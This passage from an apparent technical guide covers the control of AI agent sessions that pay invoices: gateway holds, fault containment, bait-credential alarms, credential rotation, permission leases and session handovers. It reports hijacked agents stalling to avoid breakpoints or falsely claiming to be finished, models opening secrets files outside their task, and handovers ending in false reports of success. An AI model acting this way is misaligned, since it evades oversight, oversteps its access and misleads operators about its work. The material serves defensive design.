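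Finally, *w* may be much longer than expected. *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs* (Hayden, Saur and colleagues) discusses updating a running program only when all its threads have stopped at chosen points. Several researchers had warned that this could delay an update for too long, or forever. An agent can have the same problem if it is stuck in a loop or waiting for a supplier who never replies. A hijacked agent may also deliberately keep itself busy to avoid reaching a breakpoint.

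The operator should therefore set a deadline when the wait begins. With a 10% chance of compromise, P would have two minutes to reach a breakpoint before the gateway cut it off. A clock outside the session has to enforce the deadline, and the gateway or the payment service should determine whether P has reached a breakpoint. If P is the session under suspicion, the operator should give little weight to its report that it has nearly finished.

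### Letting one payment finish

The operator can often combine stopping and waiting by placing a hold at the gateway, which blocks new payments from P but lets the one under way finish. Once the bank confirms the payment for invoice 318, P is at a breakpoint, and the operator can revoke its authority or, if the alarm was false, release the hold.

The steps are simple, but their order matters:

1. The gateway stops admitting new payment requests from P and stops passing it new work from R.
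2. The payment service continues with the payment it has already accepted, and the company waits for the bank's answer.
3. If the answer doesn't arrive by the deadline, the operator revokes P's authority and records the payment's outcome as unknown.
4. If it does arrive, the operator decides whether to revoke or resume.

The first step brings P close to meeting Kramer and Magee's four conditions without needing P to cooperate. Their method depended on components following an instruction to stop starting transactions. A hijacked session might ignore it, but can't get past a gateway that refuses its requests. The hold belongs at the gateway because Khan's tests showed that a pause inside an agent framework may let a parallel branch keep running.

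The hold also limits the company's possible loss from P to one payment of €1,000, however long the bank takes to answer. Letting P finish is worthwhile if *p* × €1,000 is less than €400, which means *p* must be below 40%. Without the hold, a 10-minute wait would have been worthwhile only if *p* were below 2%. If *p* is above 40%, or the payment itself looks suspicious, the operator should also try to block the payment at the payment service.

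Holding payments can cause problems. Suppliers wait for their money, a reservation at the bank may lapse, and a tool that gets no answer may time out and try again. A payment that was correct at 14:00 may be wrong by 16:00 because the supplier has cancelled the order or somebody has paid by hand, so the operator should recheck held payments before releasing them. A hold on payments also doesn't stop P from reading data. If the operator is worried that P is sending invoices to an outsider, the gateway also has to block P's access to data and its outgoing messages.

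Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar range of responses for large groups of agents that trade with one another. Their mildest circuit breakers limit how fast particular agents can make requests or raise the price of each transaction, and their strongest pause all non-essential activity. After an automatic halt, the anomaly is sent for analysis, and normal operation resumes once someone has identified it and, if necessary, contained it. They propose this for a future economy of agents and report no measurements. On a smaller scale, an automatic hold followed by a human decision suits the invoice mandate well, because software can react between two of P's payments and a wrong hold is easy to undo.

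### How far a fault has spread

Suppose the problem began with R, which read a forged letter at 13:20 and matched several invoices to a thief's bank account. At 14:00, P is working through those matches and L is posting the results. Nobody has stolen a credential, and every session is acting within its mandate. If the operator stops only R, P will pay the thief. Stopping every session would prevent that, but it would also leave honest suppliers unpaid and halt L's month-end closing.

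Zhan and colleagues built Airlock, the system behind the lamp experiment described earlier, to find a response between these two. It keeps a record of which agent has read which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the record forward to everything that output has influenced, and then blocks the affected work. The default method, called full quarantine, pauses every affected task and withdraws its ability to act. A more selective method, the optimised cut, looks for the least costly set of controls that still separates the fault from anything it must not reach:

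minimise Σ *k*(*a*) over all *a* in *C*, so that no path remains from the fault to a protected effect.

*C* is the set of controls that the system applies, such as holding a task or revoking a permission, and *k*(*a*) is the estimated amount of healthy work that control *a* would stop. The operator decides in advance which effects need protection.

In the smart-home service, the assistant answers users' questions and controls the lamp. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the planner's schedule. The table gives the average results over five runs, each with the same alert 15 seconds into the assistant's work.

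| What the operator stops | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Answers based on the faulty schedule | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| The planner's faulty output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| The planner's future connections | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| The planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Every device command | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| All affected work (full quarantine) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
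| Only the assistant's permission to control the lamp (optimised cut) | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Stopping the planner came too late because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also blocked the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong. Both of Airlock's methods protected the lamp without blocking the automation agent.

The optimised cut kept the assistant running, but almost all its remaining answers relied on the faulty schedule. The researchers had classed answers as unprotected, so the method worked as designed. An operator might well prefer no answer to a wrong one. For the invoice mandate, the same mistake would be protecting payments but forgetting emails. P would stop paying the thief, but D would keep telling suppliers that their money had been sent to the new account.

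The result was different when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. Blocking the planner's output then prevented every wrong command and left all 45 answers correct. Each of Airlock's methods stopped that first read in only one of five runs, and they averaged 9 correct answers out of 45. An operator who notices a bad output immediately should therefore block it first and trace its effects afterwards.

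### Tests with language models and other frameworks

The automated agents in that service followed fixed plans, so Zhan and colleagues also built a system in which language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. They corrupted one booking and ran the system 161 times, using six combinations of models. In every run with a corrupted booking, the model that read it accepted it. Across 20 runs without containment, using Gemma 4 and three commercial models, the agents issued 75 wrong lamp commands or room announcements after the alert. With either of Airlock's methods, the agents issued none after the alert, whichever models they used.

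When the fault entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly, and only the question about the corrupted room went wrong. The assistant did better here than in the lamp experiment because the fault affected only one booking in the calendar.

A comparison with existing frameworks shows the same choice between stopping too little and stopping too much. All the systems ran the same multi-agent workflows with the same faults.

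| Response | Runs with no faulty effect after the alert | Median share of healthy work kept without redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a saved checkpoint and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

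The shares of work in the table refer to healthy tasks that the fault or the response put at risk. Returning to a checkpoint eventually completed nearly all of them, but LangGraph had to rerun 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions in the outside world. Repeating a lamp command does no harm, but repeating a supplier payment would cost the company money without the duplicate check described earlier.

The difference between Airlock's two methods, full quarantine and the optimised cut, was too small in these runs to be conclusive. It was clear only in tests where faulty agents kept creating new tasks, in which full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the optimised cut kept all of it. In the main tests, full quarantine needed less than half as many control messages as the optimised cut, so it is a sensible default for a small team of sessions.

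### What selective stopping depends on

The comparison used alerts that correctly identified the source of each fault. In practice, the head of accounts may know only that a supplier has complained about a missing payment. Airlock can search backwards from such a symptom, but it only narrows the cause to a short list of possibilities. If the operator blames the wrong output, a selective stop will miss the faulty one.

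The method also depends on a complete record of what each agent has read. The operator's register wouldn't show that P had read a match R made at 13:25, so the company would have to log those reads separately. If an agent doesn't specify which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used. This is cautious, but a session that reads widely can cause a lot of healthy work to be treated as suspect.

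The size of the deployment is another limit. With 63 agents spread over 63 logical sites, Airlock's central record fell between 52 and 91 seconds behind events, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided faulty effects after the alert. The system correctly reported that it couldn't confirm containment in any run. At P's speed, a 91-second delay could let three or four more payments through, so an operator who can't trace a fault quickly should first hold all payments and narrow the hold later.

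For the forged letter, this would mean holding every payment at 14:00 while L continues the month-end closing. The accounts staff then use the log to find the matches R made after 13:20. They release the payments that rely on earlier matches and keep the others on hold. R stays stopped, since it may still have the forged letter in its working state.

### When the alarm is false

All these choices assume that something is probably wrong, but the gateway in *Optional Traps* also revoked a legitimate agent for using the planted credential. Security teams normally treat the use of such bait as strong evidence because an honest user has no reason to use it, but a language model may do so because it looks useful.

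A strong signal can still leave *p* quite low when real attacks are rare. In the main controlled study of *Optional Traps*, 19 of 20 attacking sessions took the bait. Suppose that 1 in 100 honest sessions also takes it and that 1 session in 1,000 is really compromised. The last two figures are invented. The chance that a session caught by the bait is compromised is then

(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

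With P's figures, this would justify a wait of a little over two minutes. The signal certainly justifies an immediate hold on new payments, but it is weak grounds for ending the mandate permanently. If attackers were present in 1 session in 20, the same signal would put the chance of an attack above 80%, and the operator should cut the session off.

*Optional Traps* recommends responses that are narrow and reversible, such as the 15-minute revocation used in its tests. A separate test on Google's cloud suggests that an operator can react quickly without shutting out every client. The gateway refused an attacker's request within 303 milliseconds of the start of a login to a decoy system, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement on a small test system.

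A 15-minute limit works better for reading records than for paying money. Some revoked agents in the experiment tried the planted credential again minutes later. If P's access returned automatically at 14:15, a thief could wait until then to use it. For payments, the gateway should keep refusing until a person lifts the hold. At P's normal rate, a 15-minute false alarm delays about 30 invoices, which the company can pay later that afternoon.

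Tomašev and colleagues argue that any means of stopping agents needs a matching procedure for safely resuming them when the stop proves unwarranted. Resuming is easier after a hold than after a revocation. If the operator had ended the mandate under a protocol such as Hardt's, the company would have to approve a new one before P could pay another invoice. After a hold, the head of accounts can confirm what P had paid, give it a new credential in case the old one was exposed, and release the waiting payments that are still correct.

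## Scheduling rotation and replacing credentials

After the false alarm, the head of accounts gave P a new credential in case somebody had copied the old one. Rotation replaces credentials routinely, whether or not anyone suspects a theft.

### What rotation is for

Thefts often go unnoticed, so a stolen credential should stop working even if nobody reports it. Suppose P's session credential changes every 48 minutes and the old one then stops working. A thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 24 minutes on average and 48 at most. With an eight-hour credential, the average would be four hours. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who intercepts a travel-booking agent's token on public Wi-Fi and uses it to change flights days after the session ended. Rotation doesn't help against a thief who can copy each replacement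 too.

Rotation also ends authority that nobody has renewed. OpenAI's *Access tokens* documentation for its coding agent Codex warns that long-lived tokens can stay active after the workflow they served has changed. It advises customers to choose an expiry such as 7, 30, 60 or 90 days. In January 2025 the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, recommended that refresh tokens expire if a program hasn't used them for some time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the state that agents keep between sessions, found almost no work on retiring a token when the authority behind it lapses.

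Before each replacement, the issuing service can also check that the mandate is still in force, that the head of accounts still has that job, and that P's payments are below the ceiling. Software should make these checks, because a person asked every 48 minutes would get ten requests in an eight-hour day and might soon approve them without reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. A person could instead review the mandate once a week.

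Regular rotation also gives companies practice for emergencies. Ping Identity's *Rotate keys*, a guide to security plug-ins for web servers, warns companies not to try key rotation for the first time while recovering from a compromise.

### Tokens, credentials and sessions

An operator can replace an access token, the credential behind it, or the whole session. Each replacement solves a different problem.

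| What the operator replaces | What stays the same | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| P's access token, every 15 minutes | Session credential, working state, mandate | A token stolen on its way to a service |
| P's session credential | Working state, mandate | A stolen session credential, which a thief could use to get more tokens |
| P itself, with its credentials | Mandate | Working state that has become outdated, confused or corrupted |

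P can refresh an access token while it waits for the bank, so the refresh doesn't need a breakpoint. The other two replacements are safer at a breakpoint.

An agent can keep its identity while its credentials change. *SoulAuth* (2026) applies this principle in an identity system for long-lived agents. It cites the World Wide Web Consortium's decentralised identifiers, whose holders can change their keys without changing the identifier. For jobs lasting days or weeks, South recommends giving the agent a lasting identity separate from the user's login, but warns that such an identity is a valuable target for thieves. In the invoice case, the register would list each new session and credential under the same mandate.

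An agent's work can also deteriorate over a long session even if nothing is stolen. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that a coding agent run for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Summarising its conversation didn't solve this, but resetting the session every hour helped. The agent's notes were kept in files that survived each reset.

### A test for a breakpoint

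To schedule rotation at breakpoints, software needs a test it can apply. A session is at a breakpoint if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It has no effect under way.
2. It has no earlier effect whose outcome is unknown.
3. It holds no lock or reservation.
4. It isn't waiting for an approval.
5. It has saved everything needed to continue the work.

| Condition | R, matching invoices | P, making payments | L, posting to the ledger |
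|---|---|---|---|
| No effect under way | R has finished recording its latest match | The bank has no payment of P's in progress | L has posted both sides of the latest entry |
| No unknown outcome | The database has confirmed the match | The bank has confirmed or refused every payment | The ledger has confirmed every entry |
| No lock or reservation | No invoice is locked for matching | The bank is holding no money for an unfinished payment | No account or accounting period is locked |
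| No approval pending | No match is waiting for a clerk | No payment is waiting for the head of accounts | No correction is waiting for sign-off |
| State saved | The matches so far and the work assigned to D | The payments so far, with the bank's references | The last entry posted under each mandate |

R and P can reach a breakpoint after almost every invoice. L may have to wait much longer, because closing the month can lock an accounting period for half an hour. D has its own session and credential, so it can keep working while the operator replaces R.

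A session that looks idle may still have an action in progress, like the queued message in Zhu and Wang's example. The operator can rotate P before the payments queued for 17:00 go out if the payment service can release them without P's old credential. If the service checks that credential again at 17:00, the operator must attach the payments to the new credential before rotating P, or they will fail.

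A good time to run the test is when an agent framework saves its progress. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of 12 systems that save and restore agents, reports that LangGraph saves between rounds of scheduled steps. Another framework saves by default whenever a task finishes. These checkpoints include the conversation, the workflow's progress and pending steps, but not the agent's files or running programs, so they meet only part of the fifth condition.

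*TenonAgent* (2026) applies a similar test before shutting down an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs programs, to free memory between actions. All programs started by the last action must have ended, and the controller, which manages the workflow from outside the sandbox, must have recorded their results. The next action must not depend on an open connection or a background program. Anything that later actions need must be in designated folders, and the controller must hold the conversation and the record of progress. If a workflow fails to meet one of these conditions, for instance by starting a server it will need later, the controller keeps the sandbox running. Rotation software should likewise assume there is no breakpoint until all five conditions are met.

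### Who declares the breakpoint

The agent often has the best information about whether a piece of work is finished, but its judgement can be poor. In *Is this machine playing?*, the model often signalled that it was done when the researchers wanted it to carry on, so their software automatically told it not to stop.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, tested a similar decision about when search agents should replace a long working record with a summary. When the model GLM-4.7-Flash chose freely, it answered 41.0% of questions correctly, about the same as the 41.5% it achieved when software summarised at a fixed threshold. Its score rose to 46.4% when it had to follow a written rubric, which told it to summarise after finishing a sub-task, wait if it was in the middle of one, and quote evidence from its record.

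For the invoice mandate, the agent should propose a breakpoint and software outside the agent should confirm it. The gateway, the bank, the ledger and the approval system hold the evidence for the first four conditions, and the harness can check that the session has saved its state. This prevents a hijacked agent from ending a session mid-payment by falsely reporting that it has finished.

If the agent never proposes a breakpoint, the software can run the test after each tool call. P would often pass it as soon as the bank confirms a payment. If a session keeps starting new work before the previous work has finished, a hold at the gateway can create a breakpoint. A session that still doesn't reach one loses its authority at a fixed age. If this happens repeatedly, the operator should investigate.

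### When to rotate

The schedule needs two age limits. The soft limit is the age at which the session should rotate at its next breakpoint, and the hard limit is the age at which its authority ends whatever it is doing. At each breakpoint, the session rotates if

*a* > *S* or *a* + *d* > *H*,

where *a* is the session's age, *S* is the soft limit, *d* is the expected length of the next step and *H* is the hard limit. With limits of 45 and 60 minutes, the rule gives these results:

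| Age at the breakpoint | Next step | Age after that step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 8 minutes | 40 minutes | Continue |
| 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 minutes | Continue |
| 48 minutes | 8 minutes | 56 minutes | Rotate, because the session has passed the soft limit |
| 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 70 minutes | Rotate first, because the step would pass the hard limit |

A session whose steps all take 8 minutes therefore rotates at 48 minutes. If L is due to start a 30-minute closing step at minute 40, a new session should take over first, so that it is only 30 minutes old when the step ends.

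The 15 minutes between the soft and hard limits are enough to finish any step of up to 15 minutes that starts by the soft limit, so the estimate of *d* matters only for longer steps. The gap also leaves time to retry if the issuing service is briefly unavailable. A step longer than 60 minutes doesn't fit into any session, so the developer has to divide it or the operator has to approve a longer limit.

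Estimates for long steps can be badly wrong. If L starts its step at minute 25, expecting it to take 30 minutes, and it takes 40, L will lose its authority five minutes before the step ends. If a step can't be safely interrupted, it is better to rotate immediately before it so that the new session has the full hour.

The hard limit also depends on how the issuing service sets expiry times. P's session credential lasts 60 minutes, but a 15-minute access token issued at minute 59 could work until minute 74. To enforce the limit, the service must make every access token expire no later than the session credential used to obtain it.

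Temporal, the durable-execution engine that Khan tested, has used two such limits on each workflow's record. According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the service logs a warning after 10,240 events and ends the workflow once the record exceeds 51,200. When a flag indicates that the record is getting large, the sample code in Temporal's *Continue-As-New Pattern* starts a new run and passes it the identifier of the last item processed and the number processed so far.

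Agent platforms set very different age limits. By default, Amazon's hosted agent service replaces an instance after eight hours and ends a session that has been idle for 15 minutes. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports a newer option that keeps shared sessions for up to 14 days. An operator who wants hourly rotation has to set it up. The idle limit could also end P while a payment is waiting for approval.

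### Leases for individual permissions

A single age limit gives a session the same time to read invoices as to pay them. Parkinson and colleagues propose shorter limits for more powerful permissions. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and borrows others on a lease, which ends automatically. The longest lease is

*L* / *w*,

where *L* is 60 minutes and *w* is the power of the permission. They suggest a power of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, which gives leases of 60 minutes, 20 minutes and 6 minutes 40 seconds. If paying an invoice counts as writing, P would need to renew its permission to pay at least every 20 minutes, although the session could continue. The scheduling rule still applies, with 20 minutes as the hard limit, so that the lease doesn't run out in the middle of a payment.

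An agent can also give up a permission early, for example at a breakpoint when no invoices are waiting. In addition, a budget limits how much power the agent can hold. Each borrowed permission uses up the budget for as long as the agent holds it, and all of them end if the budget runs out. Over any period of *t* minutes,

power × minutes held, summed over all leases ≤ *b* + *r* × *t* + Δ,

where *b* is the budget at the start, *r* is the amount added each minute and Δ is any extra that the owner approves. In their example, the budget starts at 600 and grows by 5 a minute. This allows at most 900 units in an hour, equivalent to holding five write permissions for the whole hour. The actual limit is slightly looser because revocation takes time.

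The paper's worked example is a short simulation, with settings that Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the model's behaviour visible. The paper contains no experiment with real agents or services. In the simulation, a coding agent reads the code first, then borrows write permission for six minutes, and uses 93 units of budget. Asking for both read and write permission for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. A second agent, following an attacker's instructions, borrows access to eight private code repositories and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out. A separate rule against combining private data, untrusted input and an outside channel stops it from publishing the code.

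These figures follow from the settings, so they don't show whether 20 minutes is the right limit for writing or whether real agents would return permissions early. Parkinson and colleagues list the second question as future research. Short leases for payments still make sense, because software can renew them without interrupting the session. The budget adds more complexity, so an operator could reasonably wait for tests before adopting it.

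### Exchanging the credentials

For ordinary rotation, OpenAI recommends creating the new token, updating the stored secret, testing the new token and then revoking the old one. For P, the exchange would work like this:

1. **Issue.** The issuing service checks the mandate and creates a new session credential.
2. **Switch.** The harness, or the proxy that holds P's credentials, starts using the new one.
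3. **Confirm.** Software makes a harmless request with the new credential through each gateway, such as looking up the status of an old payment. It also checks the logs for any program that is still using the old credential.
4. **Revoke.** The issuing service revokes the old credential and every token issued against it.

If the test fails, P can go back to the old credential while somebody fixes the problem. Ping Identity's tool similarly backs up the old key and password files and tries to restore them if the change fails. The first step in its instructions is to stop the web server, so that no requests are in progress during the change.

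Revoking the old token may not stop a session that is already using it. Codex checks its token when a run starts, and OpenAI documents only that a revoked token can't start new runs. An operator who replaces a Codex token should also end or replace any run that began with it.

Ordinary software should replace the credentials, because agents can mishandle secrets. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on a credential-rotation task. The agent opened a file of secrets outside its assignment in 11 of 24 runs, but in none of 24 runs on a control version of the task. The smaller model, Haiku, did this in 7 of 8 runs and the larger Opus in 1 of 8. In two other runs, a script that Opus ran printed one of the keys. The test was small and the task deliberately hard, but a fixed program can do the job without giving the model access to any secrets.

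### The overlap period

Between the switch and the revocation, both credentials work. This overlap lets P recover from a failed switch, but it also gives a thief with the old credential more time. The longest time a stolen credential can work is

time between rotations + overlap.

The right overlap between old and new credentials depends on how many programs share them. Cisco's *Rotate and Revoke Secrets for the Agent Principal* describes a service that keeps an old secret valid for 30 days by default. Administrators can shorten this period or revoke all the replaced secrets immediately. Thirty days may be useful if a company has to find and update many copies of a secret. If P changed its credential every 48 minutes with the same overlap, a stolen credential could still work for 30 days, so the frequent rotation would add almost no protection.

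P's credential has only one holder, and no request depends on it at a breakpoint. The old and new credentials therefore need to overlap for only one minute, which is enough to test the replacement, and a stolen credential would work for at most 49 minutes. If rotation happened during a payment, the overlap would also have to cover the bank's reply and any retry.

After a suspected theft, the order changes. If the company can't tolerate any further use of the old key, Ping Identity advises removing it before installing the new one, even though the system is unusable in between. A five-minute outage would make P pay about ten invoices late, whereas a five-minute overlap while both keys work could let a thief make ten payments of €1,000 each.

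When the issuing service replaces a stolen credential, it must not accept the old one as proof of identity, because the thief could present it too. The harness should prove its identity another way, for instance with a key held outside the session. If the thief may also have planted instructions in P's working state, the operator has to replace the session as well as the credential.

### When two sessions share a refresh token

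Some servers replace a refresh token every time a program uses it, issuing a new one along with the access token and cancelling the old one. If a thief and the rightful client both use a copy of the same token, one of them will present a cancelled token. According to the IETF, this reveals the theft, but the server can't tell which of them is the thief. It therefore revokes the active refresh token, and the rightful client has to obtain fresh authorisation.

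Two legitimate sessions that share a token can trigger the same defence. *The Rotating Token Race*, a journal entry from SAM, a platform for running coding agents, describes a case with two Codex sessions. The first session exchanged the shared refresh token for a new one, and about a minute later the second presented the old token. The platform treated the old token as possibly stolen and returned only a short-lived access token. Codex also needs a refresh token, so the second session crashed.

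SAM now accepts an old token for five minutes after replacing it and gives the session the current tokens. According to the journal entry, the risk is that a thief gets five extra minutes of limited access. That estimate seems too low, because the code in the entry also returns the current refresh token, which a thief who used the old token within the five minutes could use to keep renewing access.

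A shorter grace period reduces this risk. WorkOS's *Session resilience* describes a 30-second period during which repeating an exchange returns the same new tokens. This covers two requests made at nearly the same time, or a retry after a slow network response. WorkOS also recommends that the program keep the session and retry with the same token after a timeout or server error. If the server reports that the token is no longer valid, the user has to sign in again.

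The better solution is to give R, P and L separate refresh tokens, so that R can no longer invalidate P's token. P would still need a short grace period for its own retries. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* tells users not to share one login file between machines or concurrent jobs, and not to overwrite the file with the original copy before each run, because that discards the refreshed tokens.

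### Evidence for waiting for a breakpoint

No published experiment appears to compare rotating credentials or sessions on a fixed schedule with rotating them at task breakpoints. The preference for breakpoints is based on argument and on measurements of interrupted work.

Li and colleagues ran the closest comparison, testing when to summarise an agent's working record. One method summarised it whenever it filled 30% of the space available to the model. The other used the rubric and usually waited for the end of a sub-task. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of search questions.

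| Model | No summaries | Fixed threshold | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 54.7% | 59.2% |

The rubric improved on the fixed threshold by about five percentage points for each model. But it also tended to trigger summaries earlier, so better timing may not explain the whole gain. In a separate test on mathematics problems with a fixed schedule, 40% of the answers that changed after a summary went from right to wrong. These experiments support finishing a sub-task before discarding the working record. They didn't involve changing credentials, so they don't measure how many payments a badly timed rotation would lose or repeat.

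Other studies measure the harm from interruptions but don't test rotation. *Nexus* (2026) made a worker program fail in the middle of a task, and the retry repeated six write operations per task. Keeping a record of completed operations prevented all six and added just under a second per task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) compared interrupted and uninterrupted runs of web-browsing agents, using six models. After users changed their instructions partway through, the agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

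Rotating sessions on a fixed schedule can still work reasonably well if the agent gets a warning. In *Is this machine playing?*, the software prompted the agent five minutes before each hourly reset to update its notes. This may be enough for an agent that only reads and writes its own files, but P's session could still end before the bank answers.

Replacing a session can cause a task to fail even at a well-chosen moment. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that agents had completed successfully, summarised the working record at a point between steps, and had models finish the task from the summary. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 68.5% of cases, and the average was 56.7%. An operator should therefore be willing to replace credentials more often than sessions. P can rotate completely every 48 minutes because its working state is little more than a list of payments. For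 L's month-end closing, it may be better to replace the credential every hour and keep the session until the closing is complete.

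## Carrying the work over to a new session

When the operator replaces session P, the new session, P2, starts with its own credential and no information about what P did. If P2 receives too little of that information, it may pay an invoice twice or miss one. If it receives everything P had, it also inherits whatever was wrong with P. The operator can control what P2 receives through the handover record, the saved information a new session uses to continue the work.

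### The handover record

Suppose P started at 10:00 and reached its 60-minute hard limit at 11:00. It had sent the payment for invoice 318 at 10:59 and the bank hadn't answered, so P wasn't at a breakpoint when its authority ended. The mandate also has a daily ceiling of €1,000,000, another invented figure.

| Entry | P's record at 11:00 | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Pay approved supplier invoices; the mandate's identifier, ceiling and end date | The issuing service |
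| Finished steps | Invoices paid today, €352,000 in all, with the bank's reference for each | The bank's confirmations |
| Unknown outcomes | Invoice 318: €1,200, the payee's account, the payment identifier and the time sent | The payment service's log |
| Remaining budget | €646,800 | Calculated |
| Open approvals | Invoice 325, €40,000: approved at 10:40 but not yet paid. Invoice 331: waiting for an answer | The approval system |
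| Remaining work | Invoices that R has matched and nobody has paid | The invoice database |

The remaining budget is

ceiling − confirmed payments − payments with an unknown outcome = 1,000,000 − 352,000 − 1,200.

Counting invoice 318 as paid keeps P2 within the ceiling if the payment did go through. If the bank refused it, the €1,200 becomes available again.

Software should fill in as much of the record as it can, because P may be confused or hijacked. In a study of coding agents, *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), software entered the changed files and the latest test command, and the departing agent completed the other fields, such as uncertainty and the risk of having to undo a change. The new agent's instructions described the notes as historical evidence to check before relying on them. P2 should treat anything P wrote in its own words the same way.

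A list of finished steps doesn't guarantee that the new session will do the rest. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. One model pays the invoice, and another takes over before the receipt is sent. Starting again would pay the invoice twice, while reporting success would leave the receipt unsent.

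One method locks the list of completed actions and remaining duties before the new model proposes a plan, so the model can't drop a duty by leaving it out of the plan. Software then compares the whole plan with the list before allowing any change. A duty counts as done only when the live service returns a matching receipt.

In an audit, the lists included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. The six missing changes were updates that the request implied without naming the item to update. Later checks stopped four of them, and the other two ended in a false report of success. For P2, the unpaid invoices are easy to list, but the list could easily omit a duty that nobody wrote down, such as telling a supplier about a part payment.

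Deng and colleagues also compared versions of the method from the same handover points. The new model succeeded in 58.9% of tasks without the method, 62.1% with the list alone and 70.8% with the full method, so the checks on the plan and the receipts contributed more than the list. In these tests, a stronger model took over work from a cheaper one. They didn't involve scheduled rotation, but P2 involves the same problem of finishing work that another session began.

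### What to leave out

The record must not contain P's credentials. If it did, anyone who could read the record could make payments, and revoking P's credentials would also stop P2.

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) applies a similar rule in a protocol for software teams that include AI agents. (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle.) Before an agent can start a task, a group of validators must check it and issue a token for that task alone. When a session pauses, the protocol saves the current task, the decisions made so far, a summary of the agent's memory and the time. It doesn't save the tokens, because circumstances may change during the pause, so the validators check the task again when work resumes. Finished tasks don't run again, and people don't have to repeat their decisions.

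Prifti and colleagues prove that their protocol enforces its rules on tokens, permitted tools, blocked tasks and audit logs. The proof doesn't cover the rule on resuming, which depends on how well the software saves and restores checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint took 0.67 milliseconds in their tests, so operators have little reason to skip it.

Carrying over human decisions is riskier for payments than for most programming tasks. The head of accounts approved €40,000 for invoice 325 at 10:40. If the supplier's bank account changed at 10:50, that approval no longer covers the payment P2 would make. The record should therefore include the payee, amount, bank account and deadline that the head of accounts approved. The gateway compares these with the current details and requests a new approval if any have changed or the deadline has passed.

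P2 should take over the existing request for invoice 331, because if it sent a second one, the head of accounts might approve both. The approval system should also attach the answer to the invoice and allow only one payment under it. In one live test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), an agent resumed a second time with an edited decision, but the framework reused the first decision and the tool ran again with the old value.

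P2 shouldn't inherit the results of P's permission checks either. If the gateway allowed P to pay a supplier at 10:45, that doesn't show that P2 may pay the same supplier at 11:05.

### One unconfirmed payment

P2 first asks the bank what happened to invoice 318, using the payment identifier in the handover record. The payment service has to save this identifier before sending the payment. If it saved the identifier only after the bank replied, P2 would have nothing to search for when the reply never arrived, which is when it needs to search.

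| The bank's answer | What P2 does |
|---|---|
| Paid | Adds the bank's reference to the record and doesn't pay again |
| Refused | Records the reason, releases the €1,200 and has the invoice checked before any new attempt |
| Still in progress | Leaves invoice 318 on hold, pays other invoices and asks again later |
| No record of it | Retries with the original identifier if the bank recognises repeats; otherwise leaves the invoice on hold for a person |
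| No reply | Leaves the invoice on hold and keeps the €1,200 reserved |

"No record" is weaker evidence than "refused" that P's payment won't go through, because the request may still be waiting in a queue. If P2 sent a new payment and the old request then arrived, the company would pay twice. P2 can prevent this by reusing the original identifier, provided the bank treats requests with the same identifier as one payment. *Safe to Resume?* demonstrates a double payment by an agent that returned to a state saved before the first payment and paid again under the same approval, because no stable identifier linked the two requests.

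Engineers call such an identifier an idempotency key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it as

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, details, time period),

where the hash turns these four items into a short code. The same key must accompany every attempt at an action. If P2 calculated the key afresh, it could get a different result because it has a different agent identifier or because a new time period has begun. It should therefore copy the key from the handover record.

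Keys can also expire. The tools described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognise a repeated key for 24 hours by default. That is long enough for a rotation at 11:00, but if P stopped on Friday evening and P2 started on Monday, a tool with this limit would treat the old key as new. So P2 has to ask the bank first, even when it has the right key.

If a service doesn't support keys, *Verified Tool Calls* allows a retry only after a check confirms that the action hasn't succeeded. The original request could still arrive just after the check. The company can prevent this by having its payment service block the original request before P2 sends another. If the original request has already left the payment service, a person should settle the matter with the bank.

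### How well agents take over unfinished work

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same unfinished work and varied what each model was told about it. The 739 invented tasks involved continuing a conversation, handling orders with tools, or updating a progress report on a coding job. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, which did best.

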